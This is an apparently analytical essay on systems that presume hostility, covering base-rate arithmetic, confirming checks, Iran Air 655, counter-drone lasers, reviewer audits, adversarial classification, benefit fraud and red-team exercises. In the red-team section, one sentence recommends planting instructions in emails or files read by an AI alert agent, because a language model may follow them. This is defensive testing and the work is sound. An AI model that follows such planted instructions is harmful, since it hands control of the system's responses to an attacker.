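An independent second test raises the hostile share from 9 to 90 percent, and the operator has to run it on only 1,094 entrants. The result is still short of the 95 percent required for a penalty in the table of responses. A second test that makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing. In the last row, a tenth of the innocent people who failed the first test are certain to fail the second, perhaps because both tests rely on the same wage record, and the rest fail it at the usual rate of 1 percent. This modest overlap halves the hostile share that an independent test would give.

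An auditor should judge the second test by its false-alarm rate among innocent entrants who have already failed the first. A vendor's rate measured on the general population will mislead. The auditor can measure the right rate by collecting flagged cases that later proved innocent and running the second test on them. The rate tends to be low when the second test uses a different source of evidence. If the first test relies on an averaged wage, the second could use payslips or the date when the job ended, but not another calculation from the same annual total.

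Requiring both tests spares 989 innocent entrants a mistaken response but lets about five more hostile ones through. If missing a hostile entrant is more than about 208 times as bad as a mistaken response, the check does more harm than good even when it takes no time. This may well be true for a warship facing missiles. When a check does take time, there is room for it only if an attacker takes longer to do damage than the defender takes to detect, check and respond. A benefits agency has that time for almost every claim.

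### Waiting as a test

On a computer network, waiting can provide the second test. In *Intrusion-detection policies for IT security breaches*, Ögüt, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan (2008) began from the same base-rate problem. A company that acts on every alarm spends money responding to many false ones, while a company that ignores alarms gets nothing from its detector. They proposed a waiting-time policy, which sets how long the company should wait after an alarm before acting.

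*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that weighs the cost of each decision now against the costs it leads to later. Because companies would find this result hard to apply in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" rule, which ignores later costs. In the paper's simulations, the myopic rule behaved much like the optimal one and did better than the Bayes and m-strike policies that companies often use. A Bayes policy judges an alarm by the updated probability that the user is a hacker, and an m-strike policy acts once a user has set off a fixed number of alarms.

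The rates in the table above show why waiting can help. After one alarm, a user has a 9 percent chance of being hostile. Suppose that in the next hour an intruder has a 95 percent chance of setting off another alarm and an ordinary user has a 1 percent chance. A second alarm raises the probability that the user is hostile to 90 percent, and an hour without one lowers it to about 0.5 percent. The company learns this without questioning anyone, but any real intruder gets an extra hour of access.

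A more sensitive detector produces more alarms that need confirming, so detector settings affect how long to wait. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) therefore considers both the settings and the waiting time.

Simulations are weaker evidence than a trial in a working security centre. Waiting also has two weaknesses. First, an innocent cause can set off the same alarm repeatedly. The new backup software will do so every night, and a rule that counts three alarms as three pieces of evidence will lock the account on the third night. Second, a policy that waits an hour won't stop an intruder who needs ten minutes to encrypt a company's files. The company can deal with this by pausing the suspicious activity while it waits, so the delay doesn't help an intruder and holds up an innocent user for only an hour.

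### Iran Air 655

Several crew members on the USS Vincennes were checking one another, and their checks failed together. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the events of 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The ship's automated radar system, Aegis, used no machine learning and could not identify the type of aircraft, and people classified the aircraft and fired.

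Standing written guidance told American crews in the region to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew of Vincennes first labelled the airliner's track "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The investigators thought the military code might have come from another aircraft at the airfield, because the operator's equipment was still set to interrogate that area. The crew changed the label to F-14. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

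In the last minutes, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. It was actually climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor, and the display in front of him would have shown that. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the report without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached that view independently.

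Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could explain the petty officer's reports. A person who is sure that an attack is coming may reject information that does not fit and misread the rest until it all seems consistent. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a more mechanical explanation for at least part of the confusion. The computer had given the airliner a different track number, and when Rogers asked about the old one, the crew gave him correct figures for a US Navy jet that was descending. Both explanations could be true. A designer would respond to the first with training and better displays, and to the second by never reusing a track number during an engagement.

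Some of the checks came closer to working. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because the ship had not detected any radar signals a fighter might send out. He ran out of time when the aircraft came within about 10 miles. The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, had concluded the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes had better information.

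Crowe and General George Crist, who headed the regional command, disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Crowe thought it probably was not, because without any of the errors the label would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way. An attacker could also climb, use a civilian transponder code or fly in an air corridor, so in Crowe's view none of these cleared the aircraft. He concluded that Rogers had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise" and that the proof never came.

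Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is a serious criticism of the system. If no reading could have cleared the aircraft in the time available, better checking would not have saved it. Owners should therefore write down in advance which results will stop the response. A steady climb, a civilian code and a position inside an air corridor might each be weak evidence, but an owner can decide that all three together are enough to hold fire. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had made every Iranian track an assumed enemy.

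The first public account also repeated the crew's mistaken beliefs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially told reporters that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation contradicted all three claims.

### Two laser shots in Texas

The shots in Texas in February 2026 had more to do with a missing check than a bad one. In the first incident, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff fired a counter-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an army base next to El Paso's airport. C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026) identifies the weapon as a 20-kilowatt army version of the LOCUST system, on loan from the Pentagon. Its software helps track targets, but accounts of both incidents describe people choosing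 to fire.

The CBP staff thought they were shooting at a Mexican drug cartel's drone. A US official told NPR that the target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the laser hit anything. Sources in DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) said staff shot down an object, but the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser had not hit a target.

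The official explanation is also disputed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace over El Paso late on 10 February for a planned ten days, but reopened it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to a cartel drone incursion and announced that the threat had been neutralised. Other officials told reporters anonymously that the FAA had closed the airspace because of the laser, according to Crellin's *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (2026). The area's member of Congress, Veronica Escobar, also doubted the cartel story. The War Zone's *Claims Swirl Around Government’s Response To Cartel Drone Threat* (2026) cites a CBS News report in which one official claimed that at least one cartel drone had been disabled, without making clear when. The balloon and drone accounts could both be true if the laser fired more than once.

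The harm from this response fell mostly on bystanders. The closure forced medical evacuation flights to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The FAA had not finished assessing the laser's risk to aircraft. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (Altman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the FAA had warned the Pentagon it would close the airspace if it did not get enough time and information. In Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work*, Iain Boyd, a laser specialist at the University of Colorado, explained that a beam that misses travels a long way and might dazzle a pilot, and that a reflective target can scatter it. The harm to bystanders is the cost C in the break-even rule, and it is present even when the target really is a cartel drone.

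On 25 February the military used the same type of laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, to shoot down what a joint official statement called a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. Officials confirmed to Altman and Newdick that it was a small CBP drone (*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, 2026). One official told Bloomberg that the CBP operators had not informed the laser unit that they were launching (Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, 2026).

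The laser unit detected a small drone flying near the border, which fits a CBP drone as well as a cartel's. A shared launch schedule or a phone call would have helped the unit tell which it was, but better tracking would not have. A check like this is worth making whenever it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If the unit had been 90 percent sure that the drone was hostile and a friendly drone was worth $10,000, a reliable answer would have been worth up to $1,000. Under new counter-drone guidance announced in January, the Pentagon could already share drone tracks with CBP's parent department, but the laser unit needed information from CBP.

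The Pentagon and the FAA reached a safety agreement after the March tests in New Mexico that Ding (2026) reported in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*. In its April announcement, the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft, and the Pentagon agreed to keep coordinating with the agency. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement also allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency closures. These measures address the beam's danger to passenger aircraft, but the announcement contains no procedure for identifying whose drone the crew is aiming at, which was the problem at Fort Hancock.

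Ryan (2026) reported in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* that by September the lasers had destroyed 11 drones in ten days. The military had already been using a lower rung on the ladder of responses, jamming some drones electronically to send them back towards their operators. A friendly drone turned back this way can fly again the next day. Colonel Robert Felicio, who commands the brigade involved, valued the laser because a destroyed drone "can't be used again against you". Under the rule for comparing two responses, the unit has to weigh this extra benefit against the extra harm of destroying a friendly drone and of the beam itself. The military also reported that suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75 percent, though officials acknowledged that operators might have changed routes. Neither figure shows how many of the destroyed drones were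 hostile.

### Supervisors who check and supervisors who ratify

A person who approves each response is another confirming check, and the same arithmetic applies. The value of the check depends on how well that person separates hostile entrants from innocent ones, which an organisation chart with "a human in the loop" does not show. Of the 1,094 entrants who failed the first test in the table, 9 percent were hostile. If a supervisor approves action against 99 percent of the hostile entrants and 90 percent of the innocent ones, the hostile share of those acted against rises only to about 9.5 percent. If the supervisor approves action against 95 percent of the hostile entrants and 10 percent of the innocent ones, it rises to about 47 percent.

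A supervisor can do the second job only with some evidence that the detector lacks, such as a launch schedule, a maintenance calendar or a reply from the person accused. Michigan's staff had none when they followed the same logic trees as the software, so they repeated its mistakes. The army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, and they had about a minute to find a reason not to. Office reviewers can be short of time too. If those 1,094 flags arrive each day and one person reviews them all in eight hours, each gets 26 seconds, which is only enough time to read the label and click.

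The design of the screen and the rules around it also matter. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer will approve. A better arrangement has the reviewer judge the raw evidence before seeing the system's label, which makes it harder for an expectation of attack to spread from one person to the next. It also requires anyone who disagrees to say so, because the captain of Sides had the right answer but no rule required him to send it.

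When a threat moves too fast for anyone to judge each shot, as with the missiles a Phalanx gun fires at, the supervisor's job is to decide when automatic mode is safe. An owner who says the supervisor approves each shot is claiming a check that does not exist.

An auditor cannot judge reviewers by how often they approve, because approving 99 percent of flags may be right if 99 percent of flags are hostile. The auditor can instead mix in old cases known to be innocent or hostile, without telling the reviewers which cases these are, and measure the approval rate for each kind. If reviewers approve the innocent cases nearly as often as the hostile ones, the owner should count only the detector's evidence when choosing the response, and move the response down the ladder until the reviewers have new evidence to examine.

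## Testing how adversaries exploit the presumption

Mixing old cases into a reviewer's queue measures how well the reviewer does under ordinary conditions, but a capable adversary can change those conditions. A detector that caught 90 of the last 100 hostile entrants may catch fewer of the next 100 if they have learned how it caught the others.

The simplest way to exploit a presumption of hostility is to learn what triggers the system and avoid it. A system that responds to every detection makes this easier, because each response reveals information about its triggers. If a connection drops within a second, its sender knows that something about it triggered the system. Deliberately testing a system this way is called probing. The drone operators on the Texas border may have avoided the army's lasers this way, by changing routes.

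Adversaries can also set the system off on purpose. Many companies lock an account after a few wrong passwords, on the presumption that someone is guessing. Anyone who knows an employee's user name can therefore lock that employee out by entering wrong passwords. An adversary can also cause so many false alarms that the operators ignore them or switch the system off.

Adversaries can use innocent entrants as cover. An intruder with a stolen password can pass as a member of staff. An armed group might send civilians towards a guarded line to see how the troops react, which Israeli officers have claimed happens at the yellow line in Gaza.

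### How the harm moves to the innocent

Suppose a zone has 100 hostile and 1,000 innocent entrants. The system flags 90 of the hostile ones and 10 of the innocent ones, so 90 percent of its detections are hostile. Skilled adversaries then learn to avoid the trigger, which cuts hostile detections to 20, and provoke 30 more false alarms.

| Situation | Hostile entrants flagged | Innocent entrants flagged | Hostile share of detections | Innocent entrants flagged for each hostile one |
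|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Adversaries avoid the trigger | 20 | 10 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Adversaries provoke false alarms | 90 | 40 | 69% | 0.4 |
| Adversaries do both | 20 | 40 | 33% | 2 |

The software and the base rate are the same in every row, but a flag became weaker evidence of hostility after the adversaries adapted. Its likelihood ratio fell from 90 (90 percent divided by 1 percent) to 5 (20 percent divided by 4 percent). The invented ladder of responses requires a 50 percent chance of hostility before locking an account, so locking a flagged account was easy to justify before the change and is wrong now.

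An owner who counts only flags may mistake the drop from 100 to 60 for successful deterrence. The 20 hostile entrants still being flagged are probably the least skilled, so the system now mostly flags amateurs and people who have done nothing wrong.

An owner who does notice may make things worse by loosening the trigger. Suppose the system then flags 60 hostile and 150 innocent entrants. That is 40 more hostile entrants than before and 110 more innocent ones, so only 27 percent of the added flags are right. The owner's reaction caused 110 false alarms, compared with the 30 that the adversaries caused themselves. Some adversaries would count that as a success, particularly if they want the population to resent whoever runs the system.

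Flooding overwhelms the people who investigate a detector's alerts. If a security team can investigate 100 alerts a day and normally gets 40, it investigates them all. If an adversary adds 960 harmless alerts that the team can't tell from the rest, it investigates only one in ten. Even if the detector catches 90 percent of intrusions, the team then investigates only 9 percent. At ten minutes each, the extra alerts would take 160 hours a day to investigate, while the adversary may need only a short program to produce them.

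A much smaller number of false alarms may be enough if operators lose confidence in the system. Axelsson's control-room studies suggested that most do by the time half its warnings are false. If a system has produced 90 hits and 10 false alarms, an adversary needs to provoke only 80 more false alarms to reach that point.

### What the theory assumes about who adapts

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that in spam, intrusion and fraud detection, an adversary actively changes the data to evade the classifier, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that the process producing the data does not react to the model. A classifier can therefore get worse quickly after deployment, and at the time engineers usually responded by repeatedly rebuilding it by hand.

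Dalvi and colleagues modeled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can disguise a hostile item, such as a spam message, but each change makes the item less useful, since spam without its sales pitch sells nothing. The adversary therefore chooses the disguise that gets through with the least loss of usefulness, provided it gains more by getting through than it loses. The classifier computes which disguises would be worthwhile and treats an innocent-looking item as suspicious if it could be a hostile one disguised in such a way. In tests on spam, this classifier did much better than one trained in the standard way.

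The model assumes that each player knows a great deal about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They instead studied how attackers can learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and showed that this can be done efficiently for some simple classifiers. The attacker may need only a few probes. If a rule has one fixed limit on a scale of 1,000 steps, an adversary who halves the range with each try will find it in about ten tries.

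In that game, only hostile entrants change their behaviour, but innocent people also adapt if they know what the system looks for. *Strategic Classification* (Moritz Hardt and colleagues, 2016) lets everyone adapt. The decision-maker first announces a rule, and each person then changes their own details if passing is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. The paper assumes that these changes alter how a person looks to the system but not whether the person deserves to pass. The decision-maker tries to choose a rule that will still sort people correctly after they have responded.

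For example, suppose an agency scores claims, and the genuine ones score at least 50 before claimants try to raise their scores. Raising a score by one point takes $20 of effort, such as collecting paperwork, and clearance is worth $200, so claimants will add up to 10 points to pass. If the agency announces a pass mark of 50, everyone who starts at 40 or more will pass, including many who should not. If it announces 60, only those who start at 50 or more will pass, so the agency clears exactly the genuine claims.

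The agency has lost nothing, but genuine claimants whose scores started between 50 and 60 now pay up to $200 each for a clearance that a pass mark of 50 would have given them free. They pay about $100 on average if their scores are evenly spread. Smitha Milli and colleagues called this cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). They proved that, in their model, whenever the decision-maker gains by being stricter in response to gaming, the burden on people who deserve to pass rises.

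The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some claimants work shifts or have no internet access, and pay $40 a point. They can afford only five points, so the agency will refuse genuine claimants who start between 50 and 55. Also in 2019, Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that a decision-maker facing two groups with different costs will wrongly refuse some of the disadvantaged group and wrongly accept some of the advantaged one. They also found cases where subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs benefited only the decision-maker and left both groups worse off.

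These results probably understate the harm to innocent entrants under a presumption of hostility. Strategic classification assumes that everyone can read the rule. Michigan's claimants could not have known that "I needed the money" counted as an admission of fraud, so they had no chance to adapt, while a criminal who files hundreds of claims can work out such a rule by trial and error. Neither game covers deliberate provocation, because in both, people change only their own data. An auditor can use the theory to think about avoidance and harm to honest people, but will have to test for provocation.

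### Stolen identities in pandemic unemployment aid

American unemployment insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how adversaries can hide among innocent entrants on a national scale. Gilman cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all the benefits the programme paid during the pandemic. The estimate covers fraud of every kind, not only organised identity theft, but Gilman attributes most present-day benefits fraud to organised criminal groups.

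Agencies had moved their applications online, often onto outdated computers, and had too few staff to meet demand. Criminal groups took identities from online collections of personal data, used bots to file claims in several states, and set up fake government websites to collect people's details.

A claim under a stolen identity is hard to catch because most of it is true. The name, date of birth and past wages belong to a real person who may well be eligible, so the claim can pass a wage cross-match without a discrepancy. An honest claimant whose employer reported late, or who has two jobs and a new address, looks more suspicious. If the victim later loses a job and applies, a claim already exists under that name, and the victim may have to prove who they are.

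The base rate of fraud was far higher than in most benefit programmes. If 11 to 15 percent of claims had been fraudulent (a rough guide, because the estimate measures money rather than claims), a detector with a likelihood ratio of 18 would have been right about 69 to 76 percent of the time when it flagged a claim. That could justify holding a payment for a short check, but not a penalty.

California stopped payment on about 1.1 million claims that commercial fraud-detection software had marked as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. At most about 45 percent of the flags were therefore right, and the share was probably lower, since some of the remaining claimants may have been genuine people who gave up. Gilman describes the algorithms that agencies buy as black boxes, so outsiders can't easily tell how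 much of the scoring relies on machine learning.

Michigan's false accusations began in 2013, before the pandemic theft, so an agency can wrongly accuse ordinary claimants even without an organised attack. Gilman expects the reaction to the theft to make this more common. She accepts that agencies have to fight fraud, but warns that if wider screening goes unchecked, it will catch eligible people at increasing rates.

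She also describes a reaction that affected people who had never been flagged. Starting during the pandemic, criminals in Minnesota appear to have used automated systems to steal from food, housing and other programmes. The Trump administration then cited the scandal when it froze child care and welfare funding in Democratic-led states unconnected to the crimes.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

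At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

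The cause is not public. Trevithick (2026) reported on the defence news site The War Zone (TWZ) that neither government had given an official explanation by 12 August. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause.

In preliminary accounts, three unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the three US F-15s, and one of them said its pilot had fired three missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Another of the newspaper's sources said the incident happened shortly after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, and that Kuwaiti officials were on edge. TWZ's account of the newspaper's story (2026) adds that Kuwaiti F/A-18s were in the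 air to defend against drones. A drone strike on the port of Shuaiba had killed six American soldiers the day before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

If those accounts are right, a person classified the jets and fired. None of the accounts mentions AI. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence should first query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, fly closer to identify it by eye. The former pilot said a missing reply is "not a basis to engage" without some sign of hostile intent. Nobody has established whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

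Pressure from the drones can't easily explain the whole incident. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) examines an unverified video that appears to show the F/A-18 close enough for its pilot to see what he was shooting at. A former F/A-18 pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He suggested that ground controllers might have talked the Kuwaiti pilot into seeing what he expected, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done, but thought even that was barely plausible.

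In a later interview on Iranian state television, on 17 June, three pilots who said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, claimed that their raid had so confused the Kuwaiti military that it shot down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that they described flying two old F-5 jets below 50 feet in radio silence. Trevithick, citing Iran's PressTV, puts the number of jets at three.

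Washington has not confirmed the raid. ASL19's *The Iranian F-5 Strike in Kuwait* (2026), a fact-check published in May, before the interview, found the story highly questionable because it relied on anonymous officials and had no visual evidence. Retired general Glen VanHerck, the former head of North America's air defence command, treated the raid as real in August, but it was unclear whether he had specific knowledge of it. The timing also casts some doubt on the pilots' account. They dated the raid to 1 March, the second day of the war, so the confusion would have had to last at least seven hours to affect a shoot-down at seven the next morning.

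Friendly fire also happens when nobody provokes it. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was coming in to land on its carrier. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that another American aircraft's "incorrect targeting" brought down an F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026. The Kuwait incident is therefore weak evidence that Iran deliberately exploited a presumption of hostility, though it suggests how someone could do so.

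The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why such an attack would work without touching any sensor. Suppose a pilot meets an aircraft that doesn't identify itself as friendly, and that this silence multiplies the odds that it is hostile by ten. If the pilot starts from odds of 1 to 99, the chance that the aircraft is hostile rises to about 9 percent. If a morning of drone attacks has already moved the starting odds to 1 to 1, the same silence raises the chance to about 91 percent.

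It would be a mistake to apply the drones' base rate to fighters. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 3 March that 200 fighters had taken part in the American operation. Iran sent some crewed aircraft, and Qatar shot down two of them that week, but a fighter over Kuwait was still far more likely to be American or Kuwaiti than Iranian. An auditor should ask whether the owner has a separate base rate for each type of entrant, and whether an attack by one type makes operators quicker to fire on the others.

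### Running a red-team exercise

In a red-team exercise, people whom the owner trusts play the adversary. The auditor needs a red team to try to exploit the system, a second group to play innocent entrants, operators who do their normal jobs without knowing who is who, and a referee who keeps a private record of the truth and can stop the exercise at any time.

Choosing the innocent group matters as much as choosing the attackers. The agency's own staff are unsuitable because they know which answers cause trouble. The group should include people a presumption is likely to catch, such as casual workers with irregular wages, employees who have just installed new software, or aircrew with a broken transponder. The referee should give them ordinary tasks and let them make ordinary mistakes.

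The red team should test in ways that don't subject anyone to a real response. An agency can use a copy of its system with invented claimants, a company can use volunteers' accounts, and an air defence unit can use a simulator. A real adversary could use the red team's notes, so the system's owner should limit who can read them.

The referee should first run the system without the red team to get ordinary rates. The red team then starts with only what an outsider could learn, and later gets documents a disgruntled contractor might leak. It spends separate periods on avoiding the trigger, getting the system to act against a chosen innocent participant, flooding the operators, and hiding among the innocent group. If an AI agent reads the alerts, the red team should also plant instructions in the emails or files the agent reads, since a language model may follow them.

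| Measure | What the referee records | Result that should block deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Probes needed to find the trigger | Tries until the red team can predict nine responses in ten | Finding the trigger costs less than an adversary could gain from it before the owner changes the rule |
| Innocents caught | False-alarm rate before and during the attack | The hostile share under attack is below what the response requires |
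| Provocation | Responses against the chosen participant, and the time taken to undo them | Any success, if the operator can't undo the response |
| Flooding | Share of genuine alerts that operators investigate | Operators skip the confirming check, or switch the system off with nothing to replace it |

The cost comparison in the first row depends on how quickly the owner reacts. Suppose the red team needs 40 probes to understand a benefit screen, and each probe uses up a $25 false identity, for a total of $1,000. If an adversary can then collect $4,000 on each of ten claims a month, and the owner takes a month to notice, the adversary collects $40,000 and the screen fails badly. Checking identity documents in person might raise the cost of a probe to $500 and the total to $20,000, which is still less than the adversary would collect. If the owner also noticed within a week, the adversary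 would collect about $10,000 and lose money. The in-person check also burdens honest claimants, so the exercise should measure how many of the innocent group fail it or give up.

Like Erbacher's test data, an exercise contains far too many attackers, so the referee should apply the measured detection and false-alarm rates to the zone's own base rate. If a system flags 20 percent of 50 hostile participants and 4 percent of 50 innocent ones, 83 percent of its flags are correct. At the base rate in the first table, the same rates give 33 percent. Fifty innocent participants are too few to measure a 4 percent false-alarm rate with any precision, so the referee should run more innocent cases than hostile ones.

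A system that fails the exercise may still be usable for milder responses. If the hostile share under attack is 33 percent, the owner can't use the system to lock accounts, but under the invented weights it could still pause a transfer, which needed only 5 percent. A weapon may have no milder response worth using, in which case the owner should keep automatic mode off until the fault is fixed.

A red team can prove that the system has a weakness, but its failure to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because real adversaries have more time and may have better sources. The owner should repeat the exercise after every change to the trigger and also at regular intervals, because adversaries keep learning.

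### Secrecy and unpredictability

Defenders of these systems reply that much of this depends on the adversary finding the trigger, so the owner should hide it and keep moving it. They are partly right. Suppose the rule with 1,000 steps flags only half of the entrants above its limit, chosen at random. An unflagged probe could then be above the limit, so an adversary who wants to be 97 percent sure at each stage of the search needs five unflagged probes in a row. Finding the limit could take up to 50 probes instead of ten, and the adversary may lose an account or an identity each time a probe is flagged. But flagging at random also halves the detection rate, so the method suits cases where deterring a patient adversary matters more than catching each one.

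Random inspection doesn't need much secrecy. In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using software that randomises where police set up vehicle checkpoints, and knowing this doesn't help anyone predict tomorrow's checkpoint. An innocent driver who is stopped loses a few minutes, but someone given a random penalty could fairly ask why others in the same position were not penalised.

Secrecy about the evidence is harder on innocent people than on adversaries. A criminal group can file hundreds of claims and learn from every result, but an honest claimant files once and may never find out what went wrong. Gilman blames the secrecy partly on vendors' claims of trade secrecy and on agencies' ignorance of what they have bought. These secrets also leak through staff, contractors and the vendor's other customers.

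An owner who keeps the rule secret also can't justify the presumption by pointing to warnings, because innocent entrants can't be expected to avoid triggering a rule they have no way of knowing.

The owner can publish the boundary of the zone, the kinds of evidence that count, and how an entrant can answer a flag, while keeping exact limits and the timing of inspections confidential. Anyone the owner wants to penalise should see all the evidence in their case, even though an adversary who gets the same disclosure will learn something about the trigger. If the owner believes that showing the evidence would ruin the detector, it should use the detector only to choose whom to question, and find other evidence before accusing anyone.

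## Tracking changes in who enters the zone

Red-team exercises cover adversaries who adapt on purpose, but a zone can also change when nobody is trying to beat the system. For example, families may move back after a war, customers may adopt a new kind of software, or a data supplier may start sending longer records. Engineers call this drift.

Suppose a sensor raises an alarm whenever someone enters an empty strip of land in wartime, and its operators treat everyone who sets it off as a fighter. In one month 60 people enter, 50 of them fighters, so the operators are right 83 percent of the time. Then the fighting stops and residents return to their homes and fields. The next month 1,000 people enter, including 50 fighters, and the operators are right only 5 percent of the time, even though the sensor works as it did before and would pass any factory test.

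### Changed mix, moved boundary, changed data

The returning residents changed the mix of entrants, but the share of fighters can also fall from 83 to 5 percent without anyone moving. If the owner extends the strip's boundary to include a neighbourhood of 940 civilians, there are again 50 fighters among 1,000 people. The people and the boundary can also stay the same while the records describing them change.

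| Kind of drift | What happens | Where the owner can see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mix | Different people come, or the same groups come in different numbers | Counts of entrants |
| Moved boundary | The owner extends the zone over people who were already there | The owner's own orders |
| Changed data | Records come from a new source, cover a different period or lose a field | Known cases that the detector now judges differently |

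Of all the kinds of drift, moving the boundary weakens the argument for presuming hostility the most. That argument depends partly on the idea that people who enter despite a warning have given some evidence against themselves, which doesn't apply to someone who was asleep at home when the boundary moved. Moving the boundary is also the easiest kind of drift to anticipate, because the owner chooses when to do it.

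### The yellow line in Gaza

The ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect on 10 October 2025. Under its terms, Israel was to hold 53 percent of the Gaza Strip, according to Polskie Radio's *Israel quietly builds 23-km barrier splitting off occupied Gaza Strip zone* (2026). The Israeli military marked the edge of that area, which became known as the yellow line, with yellow concrete blocks.

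An officer serving in Gaza told Green Shaulov (2026), in *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, that his battalion commander had briefed soldiers that any adult who crossed the ceasefire line was subject to "shoot to kill". As he described it, the order depended on a person's age and position, and soldiers did not need to see a weapon.

The same officers, who were watching the crossings, acknowledged that Palestinians approach or cross the line every day and that not all of them are terrorists or directly involved in hostilities. They gave no numbers, so nobody can calculate the hostile share from their account.

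They also thought that Hamas might be using some civilians to test where the troops were and how they responded. Defence officials made a similar claim in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF controls approx. 70% of Gaza Strip*, and Ynet's *IDF warns Hamas racing to build FPV drone threat* describes Hamas sending civilians with children towards the line. None of these accounts includes enough evidence to judge how often this happens. If the claim is true, it weakens the presumption, because a civilian sent by Hamas is still a civilian.

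According to the officers, Brigadier General Liron Batito, commander of the Gaza Division, changed the instruction in the weeks before Green Shaulov's report of 22 June 2026. Soldiers were now to follow a procedure for arresting suspects that generally went no further than shots at the legs. The officers linked the change to criticism after soldiers shot a Palestinian who used crutches and, in another incident, killed two aid truck drivers near the line.

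The military denied that the rules of engagement had changed. It said it had clarified procedures after incidents it considered problematic, and that soldiers must remove any threat while avoiding harm to uninvolved civilians as far as possible. The two versions may describe the same event, since a commander can tell soldiers to apply the written rules differently without changing them.

Later reports do not settle the matter. In August, reservists complained to Ganot (2026), in *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line*, that tightened rules stopped them from striking suspected Hamas members they were watching by drone. This fits the officers' account, but it concerns people on the far side of the line. On 11 October the military announced that its forces had killed a "terrorist" who had crossed the line in southern Gaza and posed an immediate threat, according to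 Israel National News' *IDF* (2026). Either version of the rules would have allowed that shooting if the threat was real.

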